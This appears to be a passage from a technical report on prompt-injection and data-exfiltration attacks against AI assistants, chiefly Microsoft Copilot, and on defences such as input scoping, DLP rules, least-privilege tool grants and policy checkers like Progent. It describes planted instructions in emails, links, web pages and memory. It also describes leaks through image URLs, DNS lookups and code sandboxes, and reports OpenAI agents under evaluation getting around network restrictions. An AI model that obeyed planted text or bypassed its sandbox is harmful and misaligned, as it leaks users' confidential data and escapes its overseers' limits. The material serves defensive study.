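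CoSnitch got its name from the way the researchers found it. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot* reports that they questioned Copilot about itself, and its explanations for refusing requests helped them map its defences. Clicking the resulting link could expose what the victim had told Copilot, as well as data from Gmail, Google Drive or a calendar if the victim had connected them.

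One part of CoSnitch did not depend on the link. When a user asked Copilot to summarize a web page, the page could plant instructions in Copilot's long-term memory, and they remained there even after the user changed passwords. This is indirect prompt injection, like EchoLeak, but with a lasting effect. If the software labels everything in memory as the user's own saved information, it wrongly attributes an outsider's text to the user.

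| Case | Disclosed | Product | How the hostile text arrived | What the victim had to do | Severity score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EchoLeak | June 2025 | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Email | Ask Copilot a work question | 9.3 |
| Reprompt | January 2026 | Consumer Copilot | Link that filled in the prompt | Click the link | – |
| SearchLeak | June 2026 | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Link that filled in the prompt | Click the link | 6.5 from Microsoft, 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database |
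| CoSnitch | August 2026 | Consumer Copilot | Link that filled in the prompt; in one part, a web page | Click the link, or ask for a summary of the page | 8.8 |
| ReLeak | December 2026 | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Email | Ask Copilot a work question | 8.6 for the code attack; no public score for the others |

The scores are a poor way to rank these cases because they can differ even when an attacker could take the same data. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails* (2026) attributes the different scores for SearchLeak to the victim's click. Microsoft counted the click as something the victim had to do, which lowers the score, and the National Vulnerability Database did not. Microsoft also rated the flaw "critical" under its own system, although 6.5 is only a medium score under CVSS.

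The link attacks expose a weakness in defences that trust text because of the channel it came through, such as OpenAI's ranking of instructions. In SearchLeak, the attacker's text arrived as user input, so a model that followed the ranking perfectly would have had a reason to obey it. Marking retrieved content as outside text would not have helped either, because the instructions weren't in that content.

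The definition of scope violation covers these cases only if "untrusted inputs" means text written by someone untrusted. If the software checks only where the text appeared, it records a user's request to search their own mailbox, and the assistant seems to have done nothing wrong.

To label the text correctly, the software has to record how the text got into the prompt box. It could treat text from a link as outside content until the user has read it and chosen to send it, which would stop a prompt from running as soon as someone clicks the link. This would help less when the user approves a long prompt without reading it. Text that Priya pastes into her request raises the same problem as the paragraphs Sam copied into the team chat.

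### What a demonstration can establish

These demonstrations prove that the attacks were possible, because researchers got past real safeguards in a product that companies used. The reports don't establish how often an attack email would have succeeded against ordinary employees, because the researchers chose the email, the mailbox and the question.

The number of disclosures doesn't measure how common leaks are. Researchers publish attacks that work, and Microsoft pays for reports, including $48,000 to Rubrik for ChatMate. More disclosures in 2026 could mean that Copilot had become easier to attack, that more people were looking, or that AI agents had made flaws easier to find.

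The five cases in the table aren't a complete list even for Copilot. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-26164* (2026), an entry in a Spanish government vulnerability catalogue, records another flaw that could leak information from Microsoft 365 Copilot, with a score of 7.5. STAR Labs (2026) lists a Copilot flaw with the same score, possibly the same one, and credits Microsoft's Office security team with finding it. Both entries are short and give little detail about how the flaws worked. Most of the cases with detailed public accounts are ones that an outside company chose to write about.

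STAR Labs also cites a forecast from the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, a statistical model that predicts attacks on known flaws. As of June 2026, the forecast chance of exploitation in the following 30 days was 0.67%. This figure covers one flaw that already had an official fix, so it can't be used to estimate how often attackers try planted instructions that nobody has reported.

No data theft is known to have occurred through EchoLeak, SearchLeak or ReLeak, but the evidence differs. Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users* reports Microsoft's statement that attackers did not reach sensitive user data through EchoLeak. For SearchLeak, ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* says there were no reports of active exploitation. Cato said it was not aware of any customers affected by ReLeak. The subheading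 of *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) attributes a stronger claim to Microsoft, that no customers were affected, but the article itself cites only Cato's statement that it was not aware of any.

Microsoft is in a better position than Cato or Copilot customers to know whether anyone used these attacks, since the image attacks sent their requests through Microsoft's own services. A victim of EchoLeak might have noticed nothing, and an attacker who found the flaw independently would have had no reason to report it. The lack of known victims makes widespread use less likely but doesn't rule out a few unnoticed thefts. For EchoLeak and ReLeak, it is also partly because Microsoft fixed the flaws before the researchers published, so criminals never had a published account of an attack that still worked.

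There is some evidence that the pattern extends beyond Microsoft. On the day Aim Labs published EchoLeak, Willison (2025) wrote that similar attacks had already appeared in "a dozen different products". He attributes them to what he calls the "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text, and a way to send data out. His count isn't a survey, and it can't be used to compare how well different companies defend their products. But none of the three conditions is specific to Copilot. Any company's assistant would meet all three if it searches private mail, reads messages from outsiders and displays images from the web.

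### Whether Microsoft has made enough progress

Cato's researchers concluded from ReLeak that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. Cato sells security products for AI systems, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion. Ravia's EchoLeak report also promoted Aim's protections. But evidence supports the criticism, because more than a year after Microsoft fixed EchoLeak, an email from a stranger could still get Copilot to send out a company's data.

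Microsoft patched all three flaws before publication. Faisal reports that Microsoft told customers in its advisory that they need to take no action. Repairs on Microsoft's servers protect every customer at once, without administrators having to install an update. Microsoft also repaired the code interpreter and image flaws at least as quickly as EchoLeak. Cato acknowledges that Microsoft's defences have evolved, but Copilot can now do more and therefore has more ways to let data out.

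The criticism applies most strongly to the outlets. Nobody has shown how to build a language model that reliably ignores planted instructions, so Microsoft's failure to do so is partly the field's failure. Keeping a sandbox off the network is a more familiar engineering problem, and Microsoft had told customers in its documentation that it was solved. Checking whether an approved image service will forward a request to a stranger's server also requires no advance in AI, and after EchoLeak, Microsoft had a specific reason to check every service on its list.

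## Limiting what the assistant reads for each request

In EchoLeak and ReLeak, Copilot retrieved a stranger's email because it resembled the employee's question and the employee had permission to read it. Copilot did not check whether it needed the email to answer the question.

*Input scoping* means deciding which sources may enter the context for each request. Access control determines what Priya may open, and it gives the same result whether she asks about the Arden deal or her holiday allowance. Her mailbox might hold years of messages, including sign-in codes and notes from a salary review. She may read all of them, but the Arden request needs only one email.

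Limiting what the assistant reads makes planted instructions less likely to enter the context and reduces the confidential material alongside them if they do. It doesn't make the model better at ignoring those instructions. An email can't influence a model that never receives it, so for excluded sources the protection is as strong as that of a parameterised query against SQL injection.

### Units of scope

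A scoping rule has to pick sources by some property that the software can check without asking the model.

| Unit | What the software must know | Effect on the Arden request |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Application | Which product holds the item | Leaving out email removes the offer; leaving out chat removes Sam's warning |
| Folder or site | Where someone filed the item | Finds the supplier's email only if Priya moved it to an Arden folder |
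| Sender | The address or domain that sent the message | Can admit the supplier and keep out every other outsider |
| Sensitivity label | A mark such as "Confidential" on the item | Can keep out the board paper, if Lee labelled it |
| Project | Which items belong to the deal | Selects all three sources and nothing else |
| Time | When someone sent or last edited the item | "Since the offer arrived" leaves out the board paper, which is older |
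| Single item | A link or name supplied by the user | Selects all three sources, if Priya can find them first |

Office software records the application and the time for every item. It also records the sender, but only as the account that sent the message, so paragraphs that Sam copied from the supplier's email count as Sam's. Folders depend on people's filing habits, and labels depend on someone applying them. A later section covers labelling.

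The project would suit Priya's request best, but the software is less likely to have a record of it. Sam's message about March may not contain the word "Arden". *Beyond Zero* (2026), a proposal for company security systems, would have AI compile this kind of information from personnel and project-management records. The system would store in advance who each person is, how their work relates to the company's data, and what the data means, because working this out during a request would take too long.

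Such records help only if they are accurate, and an outsider may be able to influence them. If an AI system assigns emails to projects by reading them, a stranger can write one that appears to belong to the Arden deal. Outsiders can manipulate search relevance in the same way, as the EchoLeak researchers did with an email written to match many different office questions.

### Where the filter sits and who sets it

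The filter has to act before any retrieved text reaches the model. If the software adds the text and tells the model to disregard it, the result depends on the model following that instruction. Checking the finished answer is too late for a different reason. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues, 2025), a position paper from Microsoft, illustrates this reason with two people called Alice and Bob.

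Bob emails Alice to suggest a meeting. In the email he hides an instruction to look up Project X's revenue in millions and propose that number as the day of the month. When Alice asks her assistant to draft a reply, it finds that the revenue is $7 million and suggests 7 May. The date looks ordinary, so Alice sends the reply, and a program that scans outgoing text for revenue figures doesn't flag it.

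An agent can search several times during one request, so the filter must apply to every search. Otherwise a planted instruction could make the model retrieve more material after a properly limited first search. The filter must also cover the conversation history. If Priya asked about the supplier's email five minutes ago, its text may still be in the context when she moves on to the board paper.

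The model that reads the content is a poor choice to set the filter. In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026) tested a defence that told an agent to get the data owner's consent whenever it received a request for information. They bypassed it with attacks that didn't look like requests. In one, the attacker created a shared page with a blank section and invited the agent to contribute its notes. Their three attacks leaked between 43.8% and 75.6% of the protected items, compared with 1.9% to 3.0% for the attacks that the defence's designers had found. These attackers talked to the agent directly rather than planting instructions in retrieved files, but in both situations the model reads the attacker's text before deciding whether a rule applies.

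That leaves the user, an administrator, or a separate model that sees only the request. Priya knows what she is trying to do, and she could name the email and the board paper. But finding them is part of the work she wanted the assistant to do, and she may not know that Sam has posted a warning. An administrator can write a rule that applies to everyone, whether or not they are paying attention, but can't anticipate which sources each request will need.

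A separate model could read Priya's request and list what the assistant can read: mail from the supplier's domain, files on the deal's site, and the team chat for the past month. The supplier can't influence this choice because the model has not read the supplier's email. The model could still choose badly. It also needs a catalogue of sources to choose from, and if that catalogue includes email subject lines, outsiders have written part of it. If the request itself came from an attacker, as in SearchLeak, the attacker decides what the assistant can read.

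Bhatt and colleagues describe CaMeL, a related design covered in a later section, as working out its steps from the user's request and then freezing them, so retrieved text can't change the plan. They write that the 7 May attack would still succeed. The likely reason is that Alice's honest request already involves reading Bob's email, searching her mailbox and writing a reply, and the attack needs no other steps. To stop it, the system would also have to limit what the search may return.

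### The Arden request without outside email

Microsoft now has a control that stops Copilot from using email from outside the organisation. The control is part of data loss prevention (DLP), a set of rules that administrators use to restrict how software handles company data. When an administrator turns it on, Microsoft compares the domain of each email's sender with the organisation's own domains. Copilot then leaves mail from any other domain out of its answers, summaries and citations. Users can still open the email themselves.

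Suppose Priya's company uses this rule. Copilot retrieves the board paper and the team chat, but the supplier's hidden instruction never reaches the model, so no classifier has to recognise it. However, the summary can include only the board's £4.6 million limit and Sam's view that March is too late. Without the offer, Tom can't tell whether the price is acceptable. Copilot notifies Priya that a company policy excluded some content, which should make her less likely to send the summary as it stands.

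Office 365 for IT Pros' *DLP Prevents Microsoft 365 Copilot from Processing External Email* (2026) describes a test of the preview version. With the DLP rule on, Copilot could not find a message from Google about payments, although it was still in the inbox. The rule also covers messages that arrived before the administrator turned it on, so the same prompt can produce a different answer afterward.

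The test also exposed a problem with judging outsiders by domain. Microsoft lets related companies link as many as five Microsoft 365 installations, but the rule still treats mail from a linked company as external. Office 365 for IT Pros notes that some organisations will object to losing information from trusted partners. It suggests using a grouping called an administrative unit to apply the rule only to likely targets, such as executives, but Microsoft lists administrative units as unsupported for this kind of policy.

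Microsoft describes the remaining material as "trusted internal sources", which is too strong because the rule checks only an email's sender. It wouldn't remove the supplier's paragraphs that Sam copied into the team chat, or catch a malicious message from a colleague's hijacked account.

Tom still needs the offer, and only the supplier's email contains it. If the company makes an exception for this supplier, the hidden instruction and the board's limit are back in the same context. A narrow scope would still keep out the sign-in codes and the salary notes, so a successful attack would expose less. But the assistant needs the limit to handle the request, and that is the figure the supplier most wants.

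Priya could split the work into two requests in separate conversations. In the first, the assistant reads only the email and reports the price and delivery date. The hidden instruction might distort that answer, but it can't make the assistant reveal the board paper, which isn't in that conversation. Priya checks the answer against the email, then starts the second request, in which the assistant reads the board paper and the chat. She types in only the price and date, "£4.2 million, March", so the second request doesn't contain the hidden instruction.

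This takes perhaps a minute for one email, but if Priya had to compare forty suppliers' offers, she would be doing most of the assistant's job herself. A later section describes software that automates the split with a quarantined model.

### Answers that several people will read

A rule about senders limits who can steer the assistant, but the filter must take into account who will read the answer to limit who learns confidential information. Bhatt and colleagues propose that a source may enter the context only if everyone involved in the interaction may read it. If P is the set of participants and A(D) is the set of people allowed to read document D, the assistant may use D only when P ⊆ A(D).

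Applied to the Arden sources, the rule gives these results:

| Where the answer goes | Participants | Sources that all of them may read |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Priya's screen | Priya | Supplier's email, board paper, team chat |
| A message to Tom | Priya and Tom | Board paper, team chat |
| A post in the team chat | Priya, Tom and Sam | Team chat |
| A reply to the supplier | Priya and the supplier | Supplier's email |

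Under this rule, a model that fully followed the hidden instruction still couldn't reveal the board's limit to the supplier, even disguised as a date, because it would never have received the limit. In Alice's case, the software would have left out the revenue figure because Bob isn't allowed to read it.

The same rule removes the offer from the message to Tom, although Priya plainly wants him to have it. Bhatt and colleagues let the assistant ask for Alice's explicit consent to use a source that the recipient can't read, if she will review the draft. If the assistant sends messages without review, it has to leave the source out. Asking about the source is probably better than asking about the finished text, because Priya can easily decide whether Tom may know what is in the supplier's email but would struggle to tell whether a paragraph conceals a number.

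If she agrees, though, the hidden instruction enters the context with the offer, and the board paper is already there. That instruction is to send the summary to the supplier as well. The software checked the sources only against Priya and Tom, so its check doesn't cover a recipient the model adds afterwards. The software has to either keep the recipients fixed or repeat the check before it sends the summary.

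Shared conversations are harder because they have more readers. Under the rule, the assistant may read only the chat itself when it answers in the team chat, and only what every employee may read when it answers in a company-wide channel. Bhatt and colleagues met the same trade-off when they applied their principle to fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a company's documents. A user may have such a model only if that user may read every document in its training data, so a model for all employees can't be trained on most confidential documents. Microsoft's Copilot Tuning uses a version of this rule.

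The list of readers can also change. If Lee joins the chat next month and can scroll back, he will see answers that the software checked against the old membership. A jointly written document raises the same issue, and Bhatt and colleagues propose that the assistant check everyone with read access before it helps revise the text.

Microsoft takes a looser approach in the preview version of Copilot for Teams group chats. Copilot answers from the data of whoever asked the question. If every member of the chat can open the sources, or if the answer comes from the web, Copilot posts the answer immediately. Otherwise, the person who asked sees a private preview and approves or rejects it. If they reject it, the whole chat gets a notice that Copilot could not share a response.

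Priya could therefore ask about the deal in the team chat, see an answer that mentions the £4.6 million limit, and decide whether Sam should have it. She gets a much more useful answer than the strict rule would allow. But this check happens after the model has written the text, and it relies on her to spot anything that shouldn't be shared. She would probably catch the limit if it appeared as a price, but not if a planted instruction had made the model disguise it as a meeting date.

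### Oversharing

The audience rule works only if the lists of permitted readers are correct. *Oversharing* means giving too many people permission to read something. If Lee had accidentally shared the board paper with the whole company, any employee's assistant could retrieve it, and the rule would allow it in a company-wide channel. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that permission lists can be wrong and that someone has to find and correct them. They also cite a 2024 news item about Copilot customers who discovered that the assistant could let them read personnel documents and their chief executives' emails.

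An assistant makes the old problem of badly shared files more visible. An employee might never come across such a file in a folder that nobody visits, but a search by meaning can find it in seconds. Excluding the file from the assistant would hide it again but leave the permission uncorrected, so anyone with the link could still open it.

Correcting permissions wouldn't help Priya, because she should have access to both the email and the board paper. Microsoft's guidance for Copilot advises administrators to reduce oversharing by disabling or restricting company-wide sharing groups and links that work for anyone. It separately points them to data loss prevention (DLP) rules for files that people may read but Copilot should not use.

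### Controls that Microsoft, Google and Slack offer

Microsoft's most developed control uses sensitivity labels. An administrator can, for example, stop Copilot from using the content of items marked "Highly Confidential". Microsoft states that these items may still appear in an answer's citations, where a title such as "Arden: maximum price" could reveal something. Such a rule covers emails sent since 1 January 2025 but not calendar invitations, and it doesn't scan files that users upload with a prompt. Changes to a rule can need four hours to take effect. The only files it originally covered were those in Microsoft's online storage, but *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files* announced an extension in 2026 to Word, Excel and PowerPoint files stored anywhere, including on a user's device.

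For whole sites, administrators can use a setting called Restricted Content Discovery. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Use Data Loss Prevention to Stop Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat from Processing* (2025) recommends using it to cover many sites at once and using labels for sensitive files elsewhere.

The rule against outside email is off by default. Microsoft has postponed the start of general release from January to June 2027, according to its *DLP to restrict processing external emails in M365 Copilot and Copilot Chat* (2026). The rule will also cover custom agents that organisations build in Copilot Studio and publish to Copilot, according to a Microsoft roadmap entry (2026).

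Microsoft had announced something similar much earlier. Ferreira (2025), in *Controls for XPIA risk from external emails in Copilot Chat*, reposted an April 2025 roadmap item in which Microsoft promised "deterministic protection" against planted instructions from unfamiliar domains, with release planned for that June. The two items have different roadmap numbers, so they may be different features. In August 2025, an adviser on the Microsoft Tech Community forum was still recommending the workaround of automatically labeling all external mail and blocking Copilot from mail with that label.

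In mid-2026, Microsoft began letting Copilot use content from private communities and private events that the user is allowed to open. Administrators can't turn this off.

Google's *Control Workspace Intelligence for generative AI features* explains how administrators can stop the Gemini assistant from searching any of four applications (Gmail, Drive, Calendar and Chat), for everyone or for chosen departments and groups. All four are on by default, and a change can take 48 hours. Turning off a source can also remove features. Without Gmail, users may lose the AI summaries in their mail search, and without Calendar, Gemini may be unable to schedule events. In *Introducing Workspace Intelligence, with admin controls* (2026), Google recommends leaving everything on.

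Gemini can still read an item in a switched-off source if the user refers to it or has it open, which is close to scoping by single item. If Priya's company used Google's products and turned off all four sources, Gemini would no longer search them for material, but she could still point it to the three items she wanted. Without the search, Gemini couldn't tell her about a warning she hadn't seen.

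Administrators can easily confuse this setting with the one that turns Gemini off inside Drive. That one removes the assistant from Drive, but Google warns that a user in Gmail can still ask it about a Drive file. Google's *Control Gemini sources for Workspace Studio flows* describes a separate control for automated workflows, which covers company content, the data that started the workflow, and public websites.

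Slack limits its AI features to what the person asking can read at that moment. Slack promises that an AI search will never return a result that an ordinary search would not. On Enterprise subscriptions, administrators can also keep Slack's assistant, Slackbot, out of particular channels, shared documents and lists. Users can link to a thread or file in their request, but Slack presents this as a way to get better answers, not as a limit on what Slackbot may read.

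Apart from the user's own choice of items, all these controls apply to every request. An administrator can block outside email or items with a certain label, but can't use these settings to allow the supplier's email for Priya's question and exclude it from her next one.

### Bug CW1226324

A standing rule can also fail because of a software fault. Early in 2026, Microsoft's Copilot Chat summarised emails marked confidential for organisations whose DLP rules should have prevented it. Microsoft tracked the fault as CW1226324 and attributed it to a code error. The fault affected the "work tab" of Copilot Chat and messages in users' Drafts and Sent Items folders, according to Computing's *Microsoft Copilot bug led to confidential emails being summarised*.

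Knutsson writes that the summaries began on 21 January, but Willing (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential Emails, Risking CX Data Security*, gives that as the date when someone first detected the problem. Microsoft began deploying a fix in early February, but Knutsson reports that it didn't disclose how many organisations the bug had affected. The bug didn't affect inboxes, but TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* points out that a sent message often includes the earlier thread, so Copilot presumably read some incoming mail as well.

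Microsoft replied, in the statement that Knutsson published, "This did not provide anyone access to information they weren't already authorized to see." This is a fair answer to the worst interpretation of the news, that Copilot had shown employees each other's confidential mail, because the user had written the emails.

But the customers had set these rules to keep the text out of the model's context even when the user was allowed to read it, and Copilot put it there anyway. There, a confidential sentence could end up in a summary that the user forwarded, or sit next to a planted instruction. Microsoft accepted part of this in the same statement, writing that Copilot is designed to exclude protected content and that the behaviour fell short of that design.

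Harry Mylonas, a cloud governance specialist quoted by The Stack, warned companies that rely on labels that "your security is only as strong as the provider's latest code push." This applies to any control that runs on a vendor's servers, including the permission filter. Customers can't inspect the code, but they can test what it does. Knutsson recommends checking that labels block Copilot and searching its activity logs for labelled emails. A company could test the labels by putting an invented fact in a draft labelled confidential and asking Copilot about it every week.

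## Limiting what the assistant can do and where its output can go

Input scoping can't protect the whole Arden request, because the supplier's offer, which Tom needs, is in the same email as the hidden instruction. Once the model has read that email alongside the board paper, the possible damage depends on what the assistant is allowed to do.

*Least privilege* is the principle that a program should have only the access its present task needs. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set it out in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) as a rule for every program and user of a computer system. Applying it doesn't require predicting what an attacker will write. An assistant without permission to email a supplier can't do so, whether the attempt results from a planted instruction or the model's own mistake.

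### Three grants for one request

Priya's assistant could receive its authority in at least three forms:

| Grant | What it allows | What happens if the model follows the supplier's hidden instruction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All of Priya's authority | Anything Priya can do in her account | The supplier gets the board's limit. A different instruction could take her salary notes or delete files. |
| Application permissions: read mail, files and chat; send mail | Reading anything she can open in those applications, and emailing anyone | The supplier gets the board's limit. The salary notes are still within reach, but the assistant can't delete files. |
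| Task grant: read these three items, send one message to Tom | Only those actions | The software refuses to send the supplier a copy. |

The task grant also ends with the task, whereas an application permission usually stays in place for later requests.

Even under the task grant, the supplier can still influence what the summary tells Tom, because the model reads the supplier's email before writing to him. If the hidden instruction causes the model to include the board's limit in that message, no harm follows, because Tom is allowed to read the board paper anyway.

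### Why application permissions are too broad

Many online services grant permissions through OAuth, a standard that lets a program act on a user's account without learning the password. The service's developers divide its functions into *scopes*, such as reading mail or sending it, and the user approves the scopes a program requests.

Some programs request more permissions than they use. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) compared the scopes that ChatGPT and Claude requested for connected services with the features they offered, and found six connections with excess permissions. ChatGPT's Gmail connection advertised only reading, but its scopes covered 50 Gmail functions, including changing and deleting mail. Scopes covering 32 would have been enough. Ordinary software has the same problem. *OAuthHub* (2026), which analysed 62 apps from Google's marketplace, gives the example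 of a Slack add-on that creates and shares Google Drive files but has permission to see, edit, create and delete every file in the user's Drive.

Choosing the smallest scope can be difficult even for a careful developer. Zhu and colleagues found that 24 of Google Calendar's 37 functions could be authorised in more than one way. Their system picks the set of scopes that permits the fewest functions. This is easy to calculate, but it gives sending a message the same weight as reading a setting. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) also points out that Zhu and colleagues don't discuss whether there is only one best set.

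Even the smallest scope would be too broad for Priya's request. For example, the usual permission to send Slack messages lets a program message anyone in the workspace.

In *Beyond OAuth*, Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue that services can't fix this by adding narrower scopes. A scope names a kind of action, such as transferring money, but a task also depends on values, such as the amount and the recipient. The number of combinations grows quickly. A hypothetical company with 1,000 employees and 100,000 documents would need 100 million scopes of the form "send this document to this colleague".

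Some values also aren't known until the task is under way. If a user asks to pay a quarter of a credit card balance, nobody can write the amount into a scope until the card company reports the balance. A proposed extension to OAuth lets a permission carry specific values, but Sharma and colleagues object that each call would then need its own permission, so the user would have to approve every step.

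### Enforcing a grant outside the model

Someone has to write the task grant in a form that a program can check, and the program has to check every tool call against it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls this requirement *complete mediation*, meaning that no request may reach a protected resource without being checked.

Software for building agents often doesn't check whether individual tool calls are authorised. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited several agent frameworks and found that they let developers choose which tools the model receives, but had no such check by default. With these defaults, a developer can withhold a file-deletion tool, but a model that has an email-sending tool can send email to anyone.

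Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, built a checker that looks at each tool's name and arguments. For Priya's request, a simplified rule might be:

`allow send_email when to == ["Tom"] and cc == [] and bcc == []`

All three fields matter, because a rule that fixed only "to" would let the model add the supplier under "cc". Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. A language model writes the initial rules from the user's request and the list of tools before the assistant has read any email, so the supplier can't influence them. Ordinary code then checks each call against the rules.

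For some tasks, the assistant can't tell what it will need until it has started work. In one of Shi and colleagues' examples, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed. The initial rules allow the agent only to find her email, but the tasks on the list are to summarise recent mail and post the summary to the user's Slack account. Progent therefore lets the model propose new rules as it learns more.

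A second program, called an SMT solver, compares each proposed policy with the current one. The proposed policy takes effect automatically only if it allows no tool call that the current policy forbids. For example, restricting Slack messages to a single recipient passes this test. A proposal that would allow even one new call needs approval.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that Progent's updates could loosen its restrictions when a tool result contains hostile text. The solver prevents this from happening silently. The supplier's email might still trick the model into proposing a change that allows emails to the supplier, and the defence then depends on whoever approves that change.

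Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a collection of simulated office, Slack, travel and banking tasks with planted instructions. Attacks on an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded 39.9% of the time without a defence and 1.0% with Progent. In the Progent test, the software automatically approved every new permission, to simulate a careless user. When the researchers kept the initial rules fixed, attacks succeeded 2.5% of the time. When a person reviewed the rules and removed inappropriate ones, no attacks succeeded. With Claude Sonnet 4, which resisted most of the attacks without Progent, Progent reduced the rate from 6.8% to 0.5%.

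Progent was less effective on a second benchmark, ASB, where it reduced the attack success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining attacks used tools whose names and descriptions resembled those of tools the task needed. Choosing which tools to offer stopped fewer attacks than checking the arguments passed to them, as a later section discusses.

Progent's rules don't cover all of the Arden grant. The rules test a call's arguments but don't count calls, so limiting the assistant to one message would require another check. One version of Progent runs as a separate program between the agent and its tools. It can't check calls to tools built into the agent, because those calls bypass it.

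MiniScope enforces broader permissions. It keeps the user's passwords and access tokens away from the agent, starts with no permissions, and works out which permission scopes the agent's plan requires. After the user approves those scopes, it checks each call against them. This added 1–6% to the running time in Zhu and colleagues' tests.

MiniScope would stop the assistant from deleting the board paper if Priya had never allowed it to delete files. It wouldn't stop the assistant from sending the copy to the supplier once she had allowed it to send mail, because both messages use the same scope. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge this limit and chose broad permissions partly to avoid asking users too many questions.

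### Turning a request into a grant

Priya asked for a summary of "where the deal stands" for Tom. If the company employs two people called Tom, a program can't write the recipient rule until it knows which one she means. She also didn't name the sources, choose between email and chat, or say whether Tom should receive the board's exact limit. A human assistant might guess all of this correctly from experience, but a program has to turn each guess into a permission.

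In PAuth, a system by Sharma and colleagues, each online service uses its own language model to work out from the user's request which call it should expect. The services also sign the values they return, so an agent can't change them. For example, if a user asks to pay a quarter of a Citi balance from a Chase account and Citi reports $1,200, Chase accepts a payment of $300. A payment of $301, or one to somebody else, triggers a question to the user.

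The researchers tested PAuth on 100 tasks, most of them from AgentDojo. It ran 71 without asking any questions. The other 29 left out information or referred to it indirectly, as in a request to add a new colleague to "the necessary channels". All 100 ran without questions after the researchers filled in the missing details.

PAuth also caught all 634 calls that the researchers had altered to depart from the task, for example by changing the recipient. However, Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark's clear descriptions favour their method, and they assume that users carefully review each request before submitting it.

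Under PAuth, Priya's request would probably trigger a question even if she named Tom's full address and all three sources, because the summary is written by a language model. PAuth can't predict what the model will write, so it represents generated text with a placeholder that no actual value can match. Progent can leave the message body unrestricted and send it without asking, but then nothing checks what the body contains.

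An assistant could fill in the missing details and show Priya a more exact request to approve. This is risky if it has already read the supplier's email, which might include a false new address for Tom. Taking his address from the company directory, which the supplier can't edit, would be safer.

No current method guarantees that the permissions granted match what the user meant. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists the translation of ordinary language into enforceable rules as an unsolved research problem. Making the translator stricter may not help, because *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) cites a study in which leading models left out permissions that tasks needed and also granted unused or sensitive ones. Zhu and colleagues reported that commercial models found the smallest set of permissions, as defined by MiniScope's own solver, only 70–83% of the time. Those models had the agent's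 exact plan, so the errors didn't come from ambiguity in the user's request.

Even a correct translation of the prompt into a task grant can authorise an attack. In SearchLeak, the attacker's text arrived as the user's own prompt, so a task grant based on it would have allowed the attacker's search. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) also warns that manipulated prompts can request more authority than the user intended.

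### The lethal trifecta

Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta" is the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. Developers can use it to decide which access to remove without writing permissions for every request.

The supplier can steal the board's limit through a planted instruction only if three conditions hold: the model reads the supplier's text, the assistant has access to the limit, and the result arrives somewhere the supplier can see. If any condition is missing, the theft fails even if the model follows the instruction. If all three hold, the attack may still fail, but that depends on the model not following the instruction.

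Suppose Priya's company removes the assistant's access to private data, so it reads only the supplier's email. The assistant can't reveal the board's limit, but it also can't tell Tom whether the price is acceptable. The email could still make the assistant send Tom a false message from Priya's account, because deceiving him doesn't require private data.

Removing the untrusted content would mean leaving out the supplier's email and any paragraphs Sam had copied from it, so Tom would lose the offer. The assistant could still accidentally include the board's limit in a reply to another supplier. The trifecta explains how an outsider can steal data, but an accidental leak needs only private data and a way to send it out.

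Willison (2026), in *OpenAI Help*, considers the way data gets out by far the easiest part to restrict while keeping the assistant useful. The Arden request partly supports him. With every outlet closed, the assistant could still compare the offer with the board's limit and show Priya a complete answer, but she would have to send it to Tom herself. A task grant could leave one outlet open, with Tom as the only permitted recipient. This would still prevent the theft as long as the supplier couldn't read Tom's messages.

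But suppose Priya asks the assistant to negotiate the delivery date with the supplier and check any price against the board paper. The assistant then has to message the person who planted the instruction. A rule about recipients has to allow that message, whether it proposes delivery in April or reveals the £4.6 million limit. To tell these two cases apart, the software has to track which information went into the text, which the next section covers.

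Some damage also happens entirely inside the company. If the assistant can edit files, the supplier's email might get it to change the board paper. Blocking every route out of the company wouldn't prevent this, but giving the assistant read-only access would.

### Displaying an answer can send data

Even an assistant with no tool for sending messages can leak data. EchoLeak, for example, put the stolen data in the web address of an image. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a similar attack on ChatGPT's Mac app in which a document or website planted instructions in the app's long-term memory. The app then sent the user's later conversations to the attacker by displaying an invisible image.

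The model doesn't need to call a tool to send data this way, because the app makes the request when it displays the model's answer. Shi and colleagues therefore exclude attacks on text output from what Progent can prevent. An app can block this leak by refusing to load images from outside addresses. Checking the addresses for long or suspicious text would be less reliable, because the board's limit takes only two digits to write.

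Reading from the web can also send data out. If the assistant opens a web page, the page's server receives the requested address, which can contain confidential information. A tool labelled "read" may therefore leak data when it reads from a source outside the company.

Other ways for data to leave are harder to spot. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, required approval for many commands that could contact unknown servers, but not for `ping`, which tests whether a computer is reachable. Before `ping` contacts a computer, it looks up the computer's numeric address from its name. Researchers put secrets into the name, and the look-up sent them to a server the researchers controlled.

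Blocking the assistant's direct connections doesn't block services that make requests for it, so those services need checking too. In 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation got around their network restrictions through a service meant to supply software packages. ReLeak used images, saved documents and a code sandbox as outlets, which is another reason to list outlets by examining what each component can contact rather than by looking for tools called "send".

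### ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode

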